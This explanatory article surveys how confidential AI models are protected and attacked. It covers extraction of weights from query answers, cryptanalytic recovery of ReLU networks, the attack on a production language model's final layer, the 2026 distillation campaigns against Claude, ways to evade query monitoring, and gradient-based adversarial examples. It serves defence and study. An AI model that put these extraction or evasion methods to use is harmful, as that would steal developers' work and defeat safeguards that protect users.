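# Gradient masking, differential privacy and cryptography as protections for confidential AI models

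## What a confidential model has to hide, and from whom

Model confidentiality means keeping a model's weights, architecture, behaviour or training data from people who have no right to them. The problem arises because most developers of large AI models sell access to a model rather than the model itself. The model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it inputs and receive answers over the internet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, attributes this arrangement to the cost of training and running a large language model, which takes specialised chips, data and engineers that few organisations have. Other developers distribute the model itself, for instance inside a phone app, and then have to protect a file on somebody else's device.

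Developers can use three kinds of technical protection: hiding or distorting gradients, adding calibrated random noise (differential privacy), and computing on encrypted data or inside protected hardware. These methods come from separate research fields, which deal with different threats. Zhou and colleagues observe that the customer is the attacker and the provider the victim in work on model stealing, while the provider is the attacker in work on cryptographic inference (running a finished model under encryption). A method designed for one of these situations may give no protection in the other.

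### The parts of a model

A very small model is enough to show what there is to hide. Suppose a company sells a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of options, for moles on the skin. It takes two measurements, the diameter *d* in millimetres and the raggedness of the border *b* on a scale from 0 to 10, and computes a score for each of three options:

- harmless: 4 − 0.5*d* − 0.3*b*
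- check again: 1 + 0.1*d* + 0.1*b*
- refer to a specialist: −3 + 0.5*d* + 0.4*b*

The nine numbers in these formulas are the weights. (Engineers call the three constants biases but usually count them as weights.) The company trained the model by adjusting these numbers until the scores fitted a collection of moles with known diagnoses. The form of the calculation, here three short sums, is the architecture. A large language model also has weights and an architecture, but with billions of weights and many layers of calculation.

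For a mole 8 millimetres wide with a border score of 4, the raw scores, called logits, are −1.2, 2.2 and 2.6. A standard formula, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of about 1, 40 and 59 per cent. The hard label is only the highest-scoring option, "refer". A customer learns much more from each query by receiving logits instead of hard labels, because logits also show how close the second-highest score was to the highest.

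A gradient is the direction and rate at which an output or an error changes as inputs or weights change. The lead of "refer" over "check again" is −4 + 0.4*d* + 0.3*b*, or 0.4 for this mole. Its gradient with respect to the two measurements is (0.4, 0.3), so each millimetre taken off the diameter reduces the lead by 0.4. Anyone who knows this can see that a reading slightly more than one millimetre too small will turn "refer" into "check again". An input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. An attacker could find one by trial and error when there are only two measurements, but an image classifier takes in thousands of pixels, and there the gradient saves a great deal of searching.

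Training relies on the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. This gradient can also reveal the training data. Suppose our mole is a training record with the correct answer "refer". Under the usual measure of error, the gradient for each weight in the "refer" formula is the predicted probability minus one, times whatever that weight multiplies. That comes to −0.409 for the constant, −3.27 for the diameter weight and −1.64 for the border weight. Dividing −3.27 and −1.64 by −0.409 gives the patient's measurements, 8 and 4. Averaging gradients over many records makes the measurements harder to recover, but the gradients themselves can still need to be kept secret.

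### Four secrets

The weights and architecture are the most obvious things to protect. In a 2024 report on the theft of weights, RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

Behaviour is a separate secret because an imitator can reproduce it without learning the weights. A rival could collect the mole classifier's answers and train a model of a different design on them, called a substitute model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, or extraction when done without permission. In their survey of model stealing, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) distinguish attacks on exact properties, such as the learned weights, from attacks that approximate behaviour. They judge copies by accuracy, which is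 how often the copy is right, and fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original, including its mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a rival who only wants a product to sell, but someone who wants to study the original's weaknesses needs fidelity.

The training data may belong to people who never dealt with the company. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone took part reveals their diagnosis.

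Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its gradients, but gradients are also sent separately from the weights. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals might train one mole classifier together by sending gradient updates to a central server while each keeps its own patient records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites an earlier review by Mo and colleagues that for this reason treats gradient confidentiality separately from the confidentiality of inputs and of the model.

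### Four attackers

A customer with query access can only send inputs and read answers. Attacks that need no other access are called query-based attacks, and they happen on a large scale. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese companies have drawn billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The operators of another campaign sought the hidden reasoning that a model generates before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they used manipulated interactions with the models and did not break encryption or compromise a database.

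A cloud host runs the model on its own machines and can read their memory unless something prevents it. Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn from it, from malicious parties, who break its rules. Some guarantees hold only against semi-honest parties. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), for example, describes a system that hides a customer's prompts from the cloud provider and the provider's weights from the customer, but it assumes a semi-honest provider and offers no defence against a malicious one. A host threatens the model's owner only when the two are different companies, and in this system the provider is both.

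The owner of a device that holds the model is in a stronger position than either. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI models on phones, describes how the owner can take apart the app or copy the device's memory while the model runs. Encrypting the stored file is not enough, because the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) assumes an owner who controls the operating system, the memory and the graphics processor, and who fully knows the architecture and the security protocol. This owner can reach everything except the keys inside a small protected area of hardware.

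*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes authorised users, who received a scrambled model legitimately and inspect it out of curiosity or commercial rivalry, from outsiders, who obtained the file illicitly and have no valid key. Outsiders may have less to work with, because they have to unlock the model before they can observe it running, as authorised users can. If the developer never locked the file, an outsider can use the model immediately.

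These attackers differ largely in their access to the model. White-box access means seeing a model's weights and gradients, and black-box access means seeing only its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term grey-box access for partial views between the two, such as seeing the intermediate values of the calculation. It also describes an arrangement that lets an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights, so white-box study does not require possessing the model.

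Sources classify access to logits differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists logits under grey-box access, whereas Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, count confidence scores among what a customer gets through ordinary queries. The NIST usage is more practical for questions of confidentiality, because scores returned with every answer are part of what the developer discloses.

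### Three families of protection

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without fixing the errors they would help the attacker find. Related methods alter the answers a service returns, so that anyone who trains a substitute model on those answers follows misleading gradients.

Differential privacy (DP) mathematically limits how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Developers meet this limit by adding a calculated amount of noise, usually during training, though some researchers have also proposed adding it to a model's answers to hinder extraction.

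Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of hardware designed to keep code and data secret from the machine's owner.

The table shows which protection researchers designed to keep each of the four secrets from each of the four attackers. Several of these protections fail in practice.

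| Secret | Customer with query access | Cloud host | Device owner | Thief with the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Noise on answers | HE or MPC with encrypted weights; TEE | TEE | Encrypted file |
| Behaviour | Altered answers; noise on answers | HE, MPC or TEE, which hide the answers from the host | None of its own: the owner can query at will | Encrypted file, which gives no answers without the key |
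| Training data | DP training | DP training; HE, MPC or TEE if the host does the training | DP training | DP training |
| Gradients | Gradient masking | HE, MPC or TEE | Gradient masking; TEE | Gradient masking; encrypted file |

Cryptography and protected hardware do not appear in the customer column because both are designed to give correct answers to authorized users, including a customer who uses those answers to copy the model. DP training, by contrast, appears in every cell of its row. Its guarantee applies to the finished weights and no later processing can undo it, so it holds even against a thief who has the entire weights file.

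Much cryptographic work also protects the customer's own input, which the table leaves out. In the simplest arrangement, a hospital encrypts its measurements and the company computes on them with unencrypted weights, so the encryption hides the patient's data from the company. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that none of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms for protecting against the provider works without the provider's cooperation.

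### What "private" can mean

A company that advertises its mole classifier as private could mean that nobody can work out who was in the training set, that hospitals' measurements stay encrypted, or that competitors cannot copy the product. Each of these can be true without the others. If the company trained with DP and then posted the nine weights on its website, the patients would still be protected, but competitors could copy the model. Weights kept in a TEE would be safer, but a customer might still infer who the patients were if the company had trained without DP.

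The official vocabulary is ambiguous too, so a claim of privacy can be checked only if it specifies both the secret and the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues note that traditional cybersecurity would use the term "confidentiality", but that research on attacks against machine learning has settled on "privacy" for both kinds of loss. They divide privacy attacks into data privacy attacks, which include membership inference and the reconstruction of training records, and model privacy attacks, which consist of model extraction. They add that DP gives no guarantee against model extraction. They also warn that cryptography used during training protects the data only during training, and that people who query the finished model may still extract information about its training data or parameters.

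### Why a stolen model matters beyond lost revenue

An attacker who copies a model turns black-box access into white-box access. Oliynyk and colleagues list this as one of two motives for stealing a model; the other is to use it without fees or limits. A rival with a faithful copy of the mole classifier can read off the gradient (0.4, 0.3) and work out which false measurement hides a dangerous mole, without sending the company another query. Errors found on a copy often carry over to the original, a property researchers call transferability. The survey cites experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which adversarial examples built on a stolen copy misled the original at a high rate. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks, so preventing it also weakens attacks that depend on knowing the weights.

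Those other attacks affect people besides the developer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which extracted models were used to infer sensitive data. An attacker who has the model file itself can also change it. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a traffic-sign app in which the attacker extracts the model, modifies it so that a hidden trigger makes it fail, and puts it back. A mark on a real sign is then enough to endanger the user.

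Copies may also lack the original's restrictions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model distilled from one with strong hacking skills could help with attacks that the original would refuse. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the risk is plausible because filters that run alongside a model do not pass into a copy trained on its answers.

Secrecy can matter even to an owner with nothing to sell. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a public agency that scores grant applications with its own model. The agency has to keep the weights and the scoring rubric from applicants, who could otherwise write their proposals to fit the score.

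## How a model can be copied from its answers

A customer who can only send inputs and read answers can still copy a model. Some attackers treat the answers as equations and solve them for the weights, while others use the answers as training data for a new model. Both methods work because answers that are useful to an honest customer also contain information about the model.

### Solving for the weights

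Suppose a service computes f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. An attacker knows that the formula has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b but does not know w₁, w₂ or b. At (0, 0) the answer is 1, which is b. At (1, 0) the answer is 4, so w₁ is 4 − 1 = 3. At (0, 1) the answer is −1, so w₂ is −1 − 1 = −2. These three queries reveal the whole model, so the attacker's copy is exact at every input. A formula of this kind with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to copy it.

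The mole classifier from the previous section has nine weights, but each answer contains three logits, so three queries are enough to copy it too. If the company returns probabilities instead, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The attacker can then work out the differences between the three formulas, which are enough to reproduce the classifier's probabilities for every mole.

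An attacker who sees only hard labels learns less, but can still find where the label changes. With a border score of 4, the classifier switches from "check again" to "refer" at a diameter of 7 millimetres, and with a border score of 0 it switches at 10. The attacker can find each point by repeatedly halving an interval, and twenty queries narrow a 10-millimetre interval to about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre. The line through the two points is 4*d* + 3*b* = 40, the true boundary between the two labels. The labels do not show how fast the lead of "refer" grows beyond that line, so the attacker learns the weights' proportions but not their size.

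Tramèr and colleagues applied equation solving to commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Vassilev and colleagues, in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, count these as the first model stealing attacks. The attacks targeted several online services and types of model, including neural networks, decision trees (which sort inputs through a series of simple tests) and logistic regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum like f and converts it into a probability. An attacker can reverse the conversion to get the equations above.

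### Training an imitation

An attacker can also copy a model by training a substitute on its answers. Unlike equation solving, this doesn't require the attacker to know the form of the calculation, and it works on models that are far too large to solve. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages, in which the attacker writes queries, records the answers, and trains the substitute to match them as closely as possible. If M is the target and M′ the substitute, the attacker looks for the M′ that minimises the sum of ℒ(M′(x), M(x)) over all the queries x, where ℒ measures how far two answers differ.

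That formula does not include the correct answer, so a substitute trained this way learns the target's mistakes too, and its fidelity (agreement with the target) can differ widely from its accuracy on the task. Suppose the mole classifier is right about 90 of 100 moles. One copy corrects all ten mistakes but makes eight new ones, so it is 92 per cent accurate and agrees with the original on 82 moles. Another copy repeats all ten mistakes and adds two, so it is 88 per cent accurate but agrees with the original on 98 moles.

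Zhao and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which a copy outperformed the model it had learned from. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who needed only query access to build competitive copies of services based on BERT, an early language model from Google.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on which ones they choose. NIST describes attackers using active learning, which selects each new query for the information it is likely to add, and reinforcement learning, which develops a strategy for choosing queries through trial and error. In their general survey of extraction, Zhao and colleagues also describe attackers who use earlier answers to design more informative queries. For the mole classifier, an informative query would lie close to the line where "check again" becomes "refer", because the substitute is most likely to be wrong there. Services that explain their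 answers can reveal even more with each query.

### Where a network's weights show

Neural networks are made of units called neurons. In the networks that cryptographers have studied most, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a rule called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. As long as no neuron switches, the network behaves like a linear formula. When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes, and an attacker can work out that neuron's weights from the change.

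The earlier formula can serve as a neuron in a very small network, f(x) = 4 · max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 7. The neuron switches at the point (0, 0.5), where its sum is exactly zero. From that point, the attacker moves a small distance ε forwards and backwards in some direction Δ and computes

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε.

Where the network is linear, the changes on the two sides cancel and the result is zero. At the bend, the result is 12 along the first input and 8 along the second, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, ignoring signs. Moving along both inputs at once gives 4. Weights with the same sign would have given 12 + 8 = 20, so the signs must be opposite. The attacker now knows the weights are some multiple of (3, −2). Because the sum is zero at (0, 0.5), the constant must be the same multiple of 1.

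The size of the multiple does not matter, because a network with the neuron 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 2 and an outer factor of 2 instead of 4 gives identical answers. The attacker does need the sign, because the neuron −3x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 is active on the opposite side of the bend. In this network the inactive side is easy to spot because the output there is flat. In a larger network, other neurons produce slopes on both sides, so the attacker needs a separate procedure to find the sign.

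In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned this idea into an attack on ReLU networks of any depth. They argued that extraction was a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Ito, Miura and Todo explain the comparison in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). A block cipher, the standard tool for encrypting data, alternates linear and nonlinear steps that depend on a secret key, and a ReLU network alternates similar steps that depend on secret weights. However, a network is much easier to analyse because it responds in proportion to a small change in its input, whereas designers build a cipher so that changing one bit of the input disrupts the whole calculation.

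Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the 2020 attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. The attacker collects many points at which the output bends and solves a set of equations at each one for a candidate neuron. Bends caused by the same neuron in the current layer give matching candidates, so the attacker groups the candidates and keeps the largest groups. After determining the signs, the attacker can calculate the first layer's output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. The process continues layer by layer until the final layer, which has no ReLU, so the attacker can recover it by solving a system of linear equations.

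The 2020 attack needed a polynomial number of queries, which means the number grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. But finding the signs took exponential time, which is impractical for all but small networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for the signs in 2024, and Foerster and colleagues combined the two methods into a complete attack the same year.

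### Copying from labels alone

All of these attacks use the model's raw scores. If the provider returns only hard labels, an attacker can still find the decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the label changes. In a ReLU network this border is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can find points on the border by repeatedly halving the interval between two inputs with different labels, then trace the border and look for the bends.

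Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but it took exponential time. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues presented one that they said ran in polynomial time. They tested parts of it with direct access to the target's internal values, which a real attacker would not have. They also left out the running time of one stage, which sorts the bends by neuron. They estimated that sorting a million points in the straightforward way would take weeks.

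Ito, Miura and Todo challenged Carlini and colleagues' polynomial claim, which assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. In trained networks, they found some neurons that stayed active on every input they tried, and others that needed exponentially more queries to switch as the network got deeper. A neuron that stays active causes no bend, so the attack cannot recover its weights. Those weights still affect every later layer, and leaving them out introduces errors that stop the attack from progressing. Neurons that are always inactive don't cause this problem because they contribute nothing to the output.

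The same paper also describes a way around this obstacle. Neurons in the next layer do switch on and off, and the resulting bends contain traces of the always-active neurons before them. The copy may not have the original's exact weights, but it gives the same answers as long as the unusual neurons stay in their normal state, which they almost always do. The objection is therefore a serious problem for proving that an attacker can recover every weight in polynomial time, but it gives a developer much less reassurance, because a thief only needs a copy that behaves identically on practically every input.

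In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo completed an attack on trained networks using labels alone. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes their new way of finding the signs. Carlini and colleagues had followed the decision boundary away from each bend to see on which side a deeper neuron switched sooner. This takes many extra queries, and they combined results from 100 to 1,000 bends. The new method uses data already collected to compare the direction of the neuron's weights with the direction of the boundary on either side of the bend. The neuron influences the boundary only where it is active, so across many bends the angle between the two directions varies more on the active side. With 50 bends per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

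The complete attack worked on smaller networks, with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons each. These were trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard collections of small greyscale images of handwritten digits and items of clothing. Every copy gave the same label as its original on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and did not resemble the training images. The result is good evidence that the attack reconstructs the network's calculation, but it does not measure how often a copy would agree with the original on real images.

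### How far the results reach

Ito and colleagues state that their attack relies on the same assumptions as earlier work. The attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input. The target is a plain ReLU network that calculates with high precision, and each neuron is connected to every neuron in the previous layer.

Some attacks no longer assume that the architecture is known. Shen and colleagues, whose attack uses raw scores, try different widths for each layer. If the guess is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in one zero for each extra neuron, so a guess of 20 neurons for a layer of 16 produces four zeros. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. Its attack recovered the architecture of every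 network tested, both from raw scores and from labels. Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising protection.

The need for arbitrary inputs and precise arithmetic is a bigger obstacle in practice. A service that accepts ordinary image files receives whole-number pixel values within a fixed range, which limits how finely an attacker can search for a bend. Rounding inside the model causes a similar problem, because the attack depends on small differences between nearly equal numbers. In the example above, changing the second input by 0.001 changes the output by 0.008, but a service that rounded to two decimal places would report 0.01.

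Extraction is also limited by the time and queries it needs, although attacks are getting faster. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed to sort 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. They then recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, from labels alone in under 13 hours. The attack took about 2.1 billion queries to recover fewer than 2,600 weights, or roughly 800,000 queries per weight. A remote service answering 100 queries a second would need about eight months to answer them all.

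On harder tasks, an attacker can recover part of a model without getting a useful copy. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, attacked two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They gave themselves privileged access to gradients, internal values and some of the true weights, and trained the rest of each copy on the target's labels. The copies agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 per cent of inputs. This was better than ordinary distillation in the same experiment, but well below the agreement reported for the smaller networks.

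Biswas and colleagues also caution that high agreement does not prove that an attacker has found the weights. When they withheld the true weights from one stage of the attack, the recovered signs became less accurate even though agreement stayed high. Networks with different weights can give the same labels, because reordering or rescaling the neurons in a layer need not change any answer. A developer who wants to know what has leaked should therefore measure how accurately the attacker recovered the weights separately from how closely the copy imitates the model's behaviour.

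### What NP-hardness does not protect

NIST's account of extraction cites Jagielski and colleagues for two findings: exact extraction is impossible, and extracting even a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same outputs, is NP-hard. The first finding does not contradict these attacks. Exact extraction is impossible because no set of answers can distinguish a network from a reordered or rescaled version of itself, and an attacker rarely needs to make that distinction.

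Under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that no efficient method can extract every possible network. Some networks may be very hard to copy, for example because a neuron switches only in a tiny region that an attacker would have to find by luck. But a method can fail on those and still succeed on the networks that developers train and sell. The always-active neurons that Ito and colleagues found are a mild example. One method fails on them, but the researchers could still reproduce the network's answers.

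A developer who wanted to rely on hardness would need evidence that typical trained networks are hard to extract, or a way to train networks that are. Cryptographers face the same requirement when designing a cipher, which must be hard to break for nearly every key. The NP-hardness result provides no such evidence for neural networks.

### One layer of a production language model

The method of looking for bends does not carry over directly from the networks in these experiments to large language models, which take text rather than arbitrary numbers and whose calculations include steps that are not piecewise linear. In their survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues judge that recovering all the parameters of a model with billions of them remains impractical. However, they say that recovering key components is possible and can give an attacker a commercial advantage or a starting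 point for other attacks.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, showed that attackers could recover part of a commercial model from its answers. The attack exploits the last step of the calculation. The model has by then condensed the text into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden dimension. It multiplies this list by a large matrix, the projection matrix, to produce one logit for every token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, but if *h* is 1,024, every list of 50,000 logits is a combination of the same 1,024 basic patterns. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 such lists will find that the later ones are combinations of the earlier ones, and can work out *h* from the point at which this begins. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover the projection matrix, except for a change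 of coordinates that cannot be determined from the answers.

Researchers recovered the projection matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then widely used, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000. The services did not return every token's score (logit), but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers used this to reveal the hidden scores a few at a time. They informed the affected providers before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

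Zhao and colleagues cite this research as showing that commercial models with billions of parameters "remain vulnerable". That is true of the final layer, but the attack did not reveal any earlier layers, and the one matrix it recovered is not a working copy of the model. Providers could block this attack by restricting an optional feature, without changing the text that customers were paying for. They have no comparable feature to remove to prevent distillation, because it uses the text itself.

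### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers, who spread requests across networks of accounts on Anthropic's own interface and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

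| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; computer use; vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents; use and coordination of tools |

The campaigns targeted particular abilities rather than Claude as a whole. In the terms used above, the companies wanted accuracy on valuable tasks, and fidelity to Claude would have mattered little to them. Some of the responses they collected were also more useful for training than ordinary answers. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the possible reasoning behind a finished response, which produces worked examples for training a reasoning model. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set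 of criteria. A developer can use these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It detected the MiniMax campaign while still under way. When Anthropic released a new model during that period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

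These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Its post contends that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't measure how much any model improved. The number of exchanges indicates the scale of the effort, not how well it worked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) linked the accusation to growing concern in the United States that Chinese firms were gaining an improper advantage. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, placed it in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models, so its complaint is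 about permission and deception.

Other American organisations have made similar allegations. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI names six Chinese companies, and OpenAI says it disrupted a coordinated campaign. This makes it less likely that Anthropic misread an isolated case, although all these accounts come from the American side of a commercial and political rivalry.

### Limiting and watching queries

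Providers can limit how many queries each customer sends or look for customers whose queries suggest copying. Limits work best against attacks that need very many queries. The attack on LeNet-5 used 2.1 billion queries, about 130 times the total that Anthropic attributed to all three companies, and few services would let one customer send that many unnoticed.

Distillation is harder to limit. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. A per-account limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would also stop much legitimate use, so the provider has to detect which accounts belong together.

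Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide well-reasoned insights. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability, are a strong sign of distillation. The company says it has built classifiers to recognise these patterns and tools to find coordinated accounts, partly by their shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It has tightened checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often, and it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Even with detection in place, the MiniMax campaign reached more than 13 million exchanges. Monitoring also requires the provider to read the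 queries, which it cannot do if customers encrypt them.

NIST advises caution about query limits and detection of suspicious queries, because motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them. The account networks Anthropic describes are a practical example. A provider can still make copying slower and more expensive, and may be able to identify who is responsible, but it cannot count on keeping the model's behaviour secret.

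Ari Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt defences that judge customers by the distribution of their queries. Karchmer proves that, for models expressible as decision trees of moderate size, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone who is copying it. The proof assumes that it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from many sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong, which is a well-studied problem in cryptography. On this assumption, an attacker can construct queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from honest ones, and can still learn the model from the answers.

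The theorem does not cover large language models, and real attackers may be much less careful than the one in the proof. Anthropic detected campaigns that exposed themselves by repeating similar prompts on a large scale. Better detection can catch more attackers like these, but Karchmer's result means a provider cannot expect a general guarantee that monitoring queries will expose every copier.

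## Gradient masking and why query-based attacks get round it

An attacker with query access may want to make a model commit a particular mistake, such as labelling a dangerous mole harmless, rather than copy it. With white-box access, the quickest way to find an input that causes such a mistake is to follow the model's gradients. Gradient masking makes those gradients useless to an attacker without removing the mistakes. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* and showed that an attacker who sees only labels can get round such defences.

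### From a gradient to an adversarial example

The mole classifier gave "refer" a lead of 0.4 over "check again" for a mole 8 millimetres wide with a border score of 4. The gradient of that lead was (0.4, 0.3). The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input by the same amount *s* in whichever direction increases the model's error:

x′ = x + *s* · sign(*g*),

where *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. For this mole, the error increases as the measurements fall. With *s* = 0.6 the attacker reports 7.4 millimetres and a border score of 3.4, which lowers the lead by 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.42 and turns "refer" into "check again".

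An image gives the attacker many more inputs to change. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a score had a gradient of only 0.01 for each number, raising every number by 0.03 would raise the score by about 0.9, and a person might not notice the change in the image.

Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If the input moves further from the original than the attacker allows, PGD returns it to the nearest permitted point. Researchers often limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255, or about 0.031. They then report the model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack.

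### Three ways a gradient becomes useless

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three causes of gradient masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One is shattered gradients, which occur when part of the calculation has no usable slope or when rounding errors make the slope wrong. For example, a defence they studied called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the digits unchanged, so the slope is zero, but raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, so no slope exists at that point. Some file formats for models on phones don't support computing gradients at all.

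Random gradients come from models that change from one run to the next, for instance by resizing each image at random or switching off random neurons. An attacker who calculates one gradient learns how to fool one version of the model, but the next query will probably run on a different one.

Gradients can also vanish or explode in very long calculations. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, multiplies the slopes of successive steps. Over a hundred steps, slopes of 0.5 give a product of about 10⁻³⁰ and slopes of 2 give about 10³⁰, neither of which helps the attacker. Some defences cause this by running an image through another network many times to clean it before classification.

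Training with differential privacy can mask gradients without the developer intending it, and so can ordinary training. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a model that was differentiable at every step and had no components of the kind known to break gradients. Inspecting a model's design is therefore not enough to rule out masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree, and proposes ways to measure it because most existing tests only detect whether it is present.

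### Defensive distillation

In 2015 Papernot and other researchers proposed a defence that seemed to stop the attacks then known at almost no cost. Defensive distillation trains one network and then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities. The developer is copying its own model here, so this has nothing to do with extraction. Both networks use a modified softmax, which divides every logit *z* by a number *T*, called the temperature:

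pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

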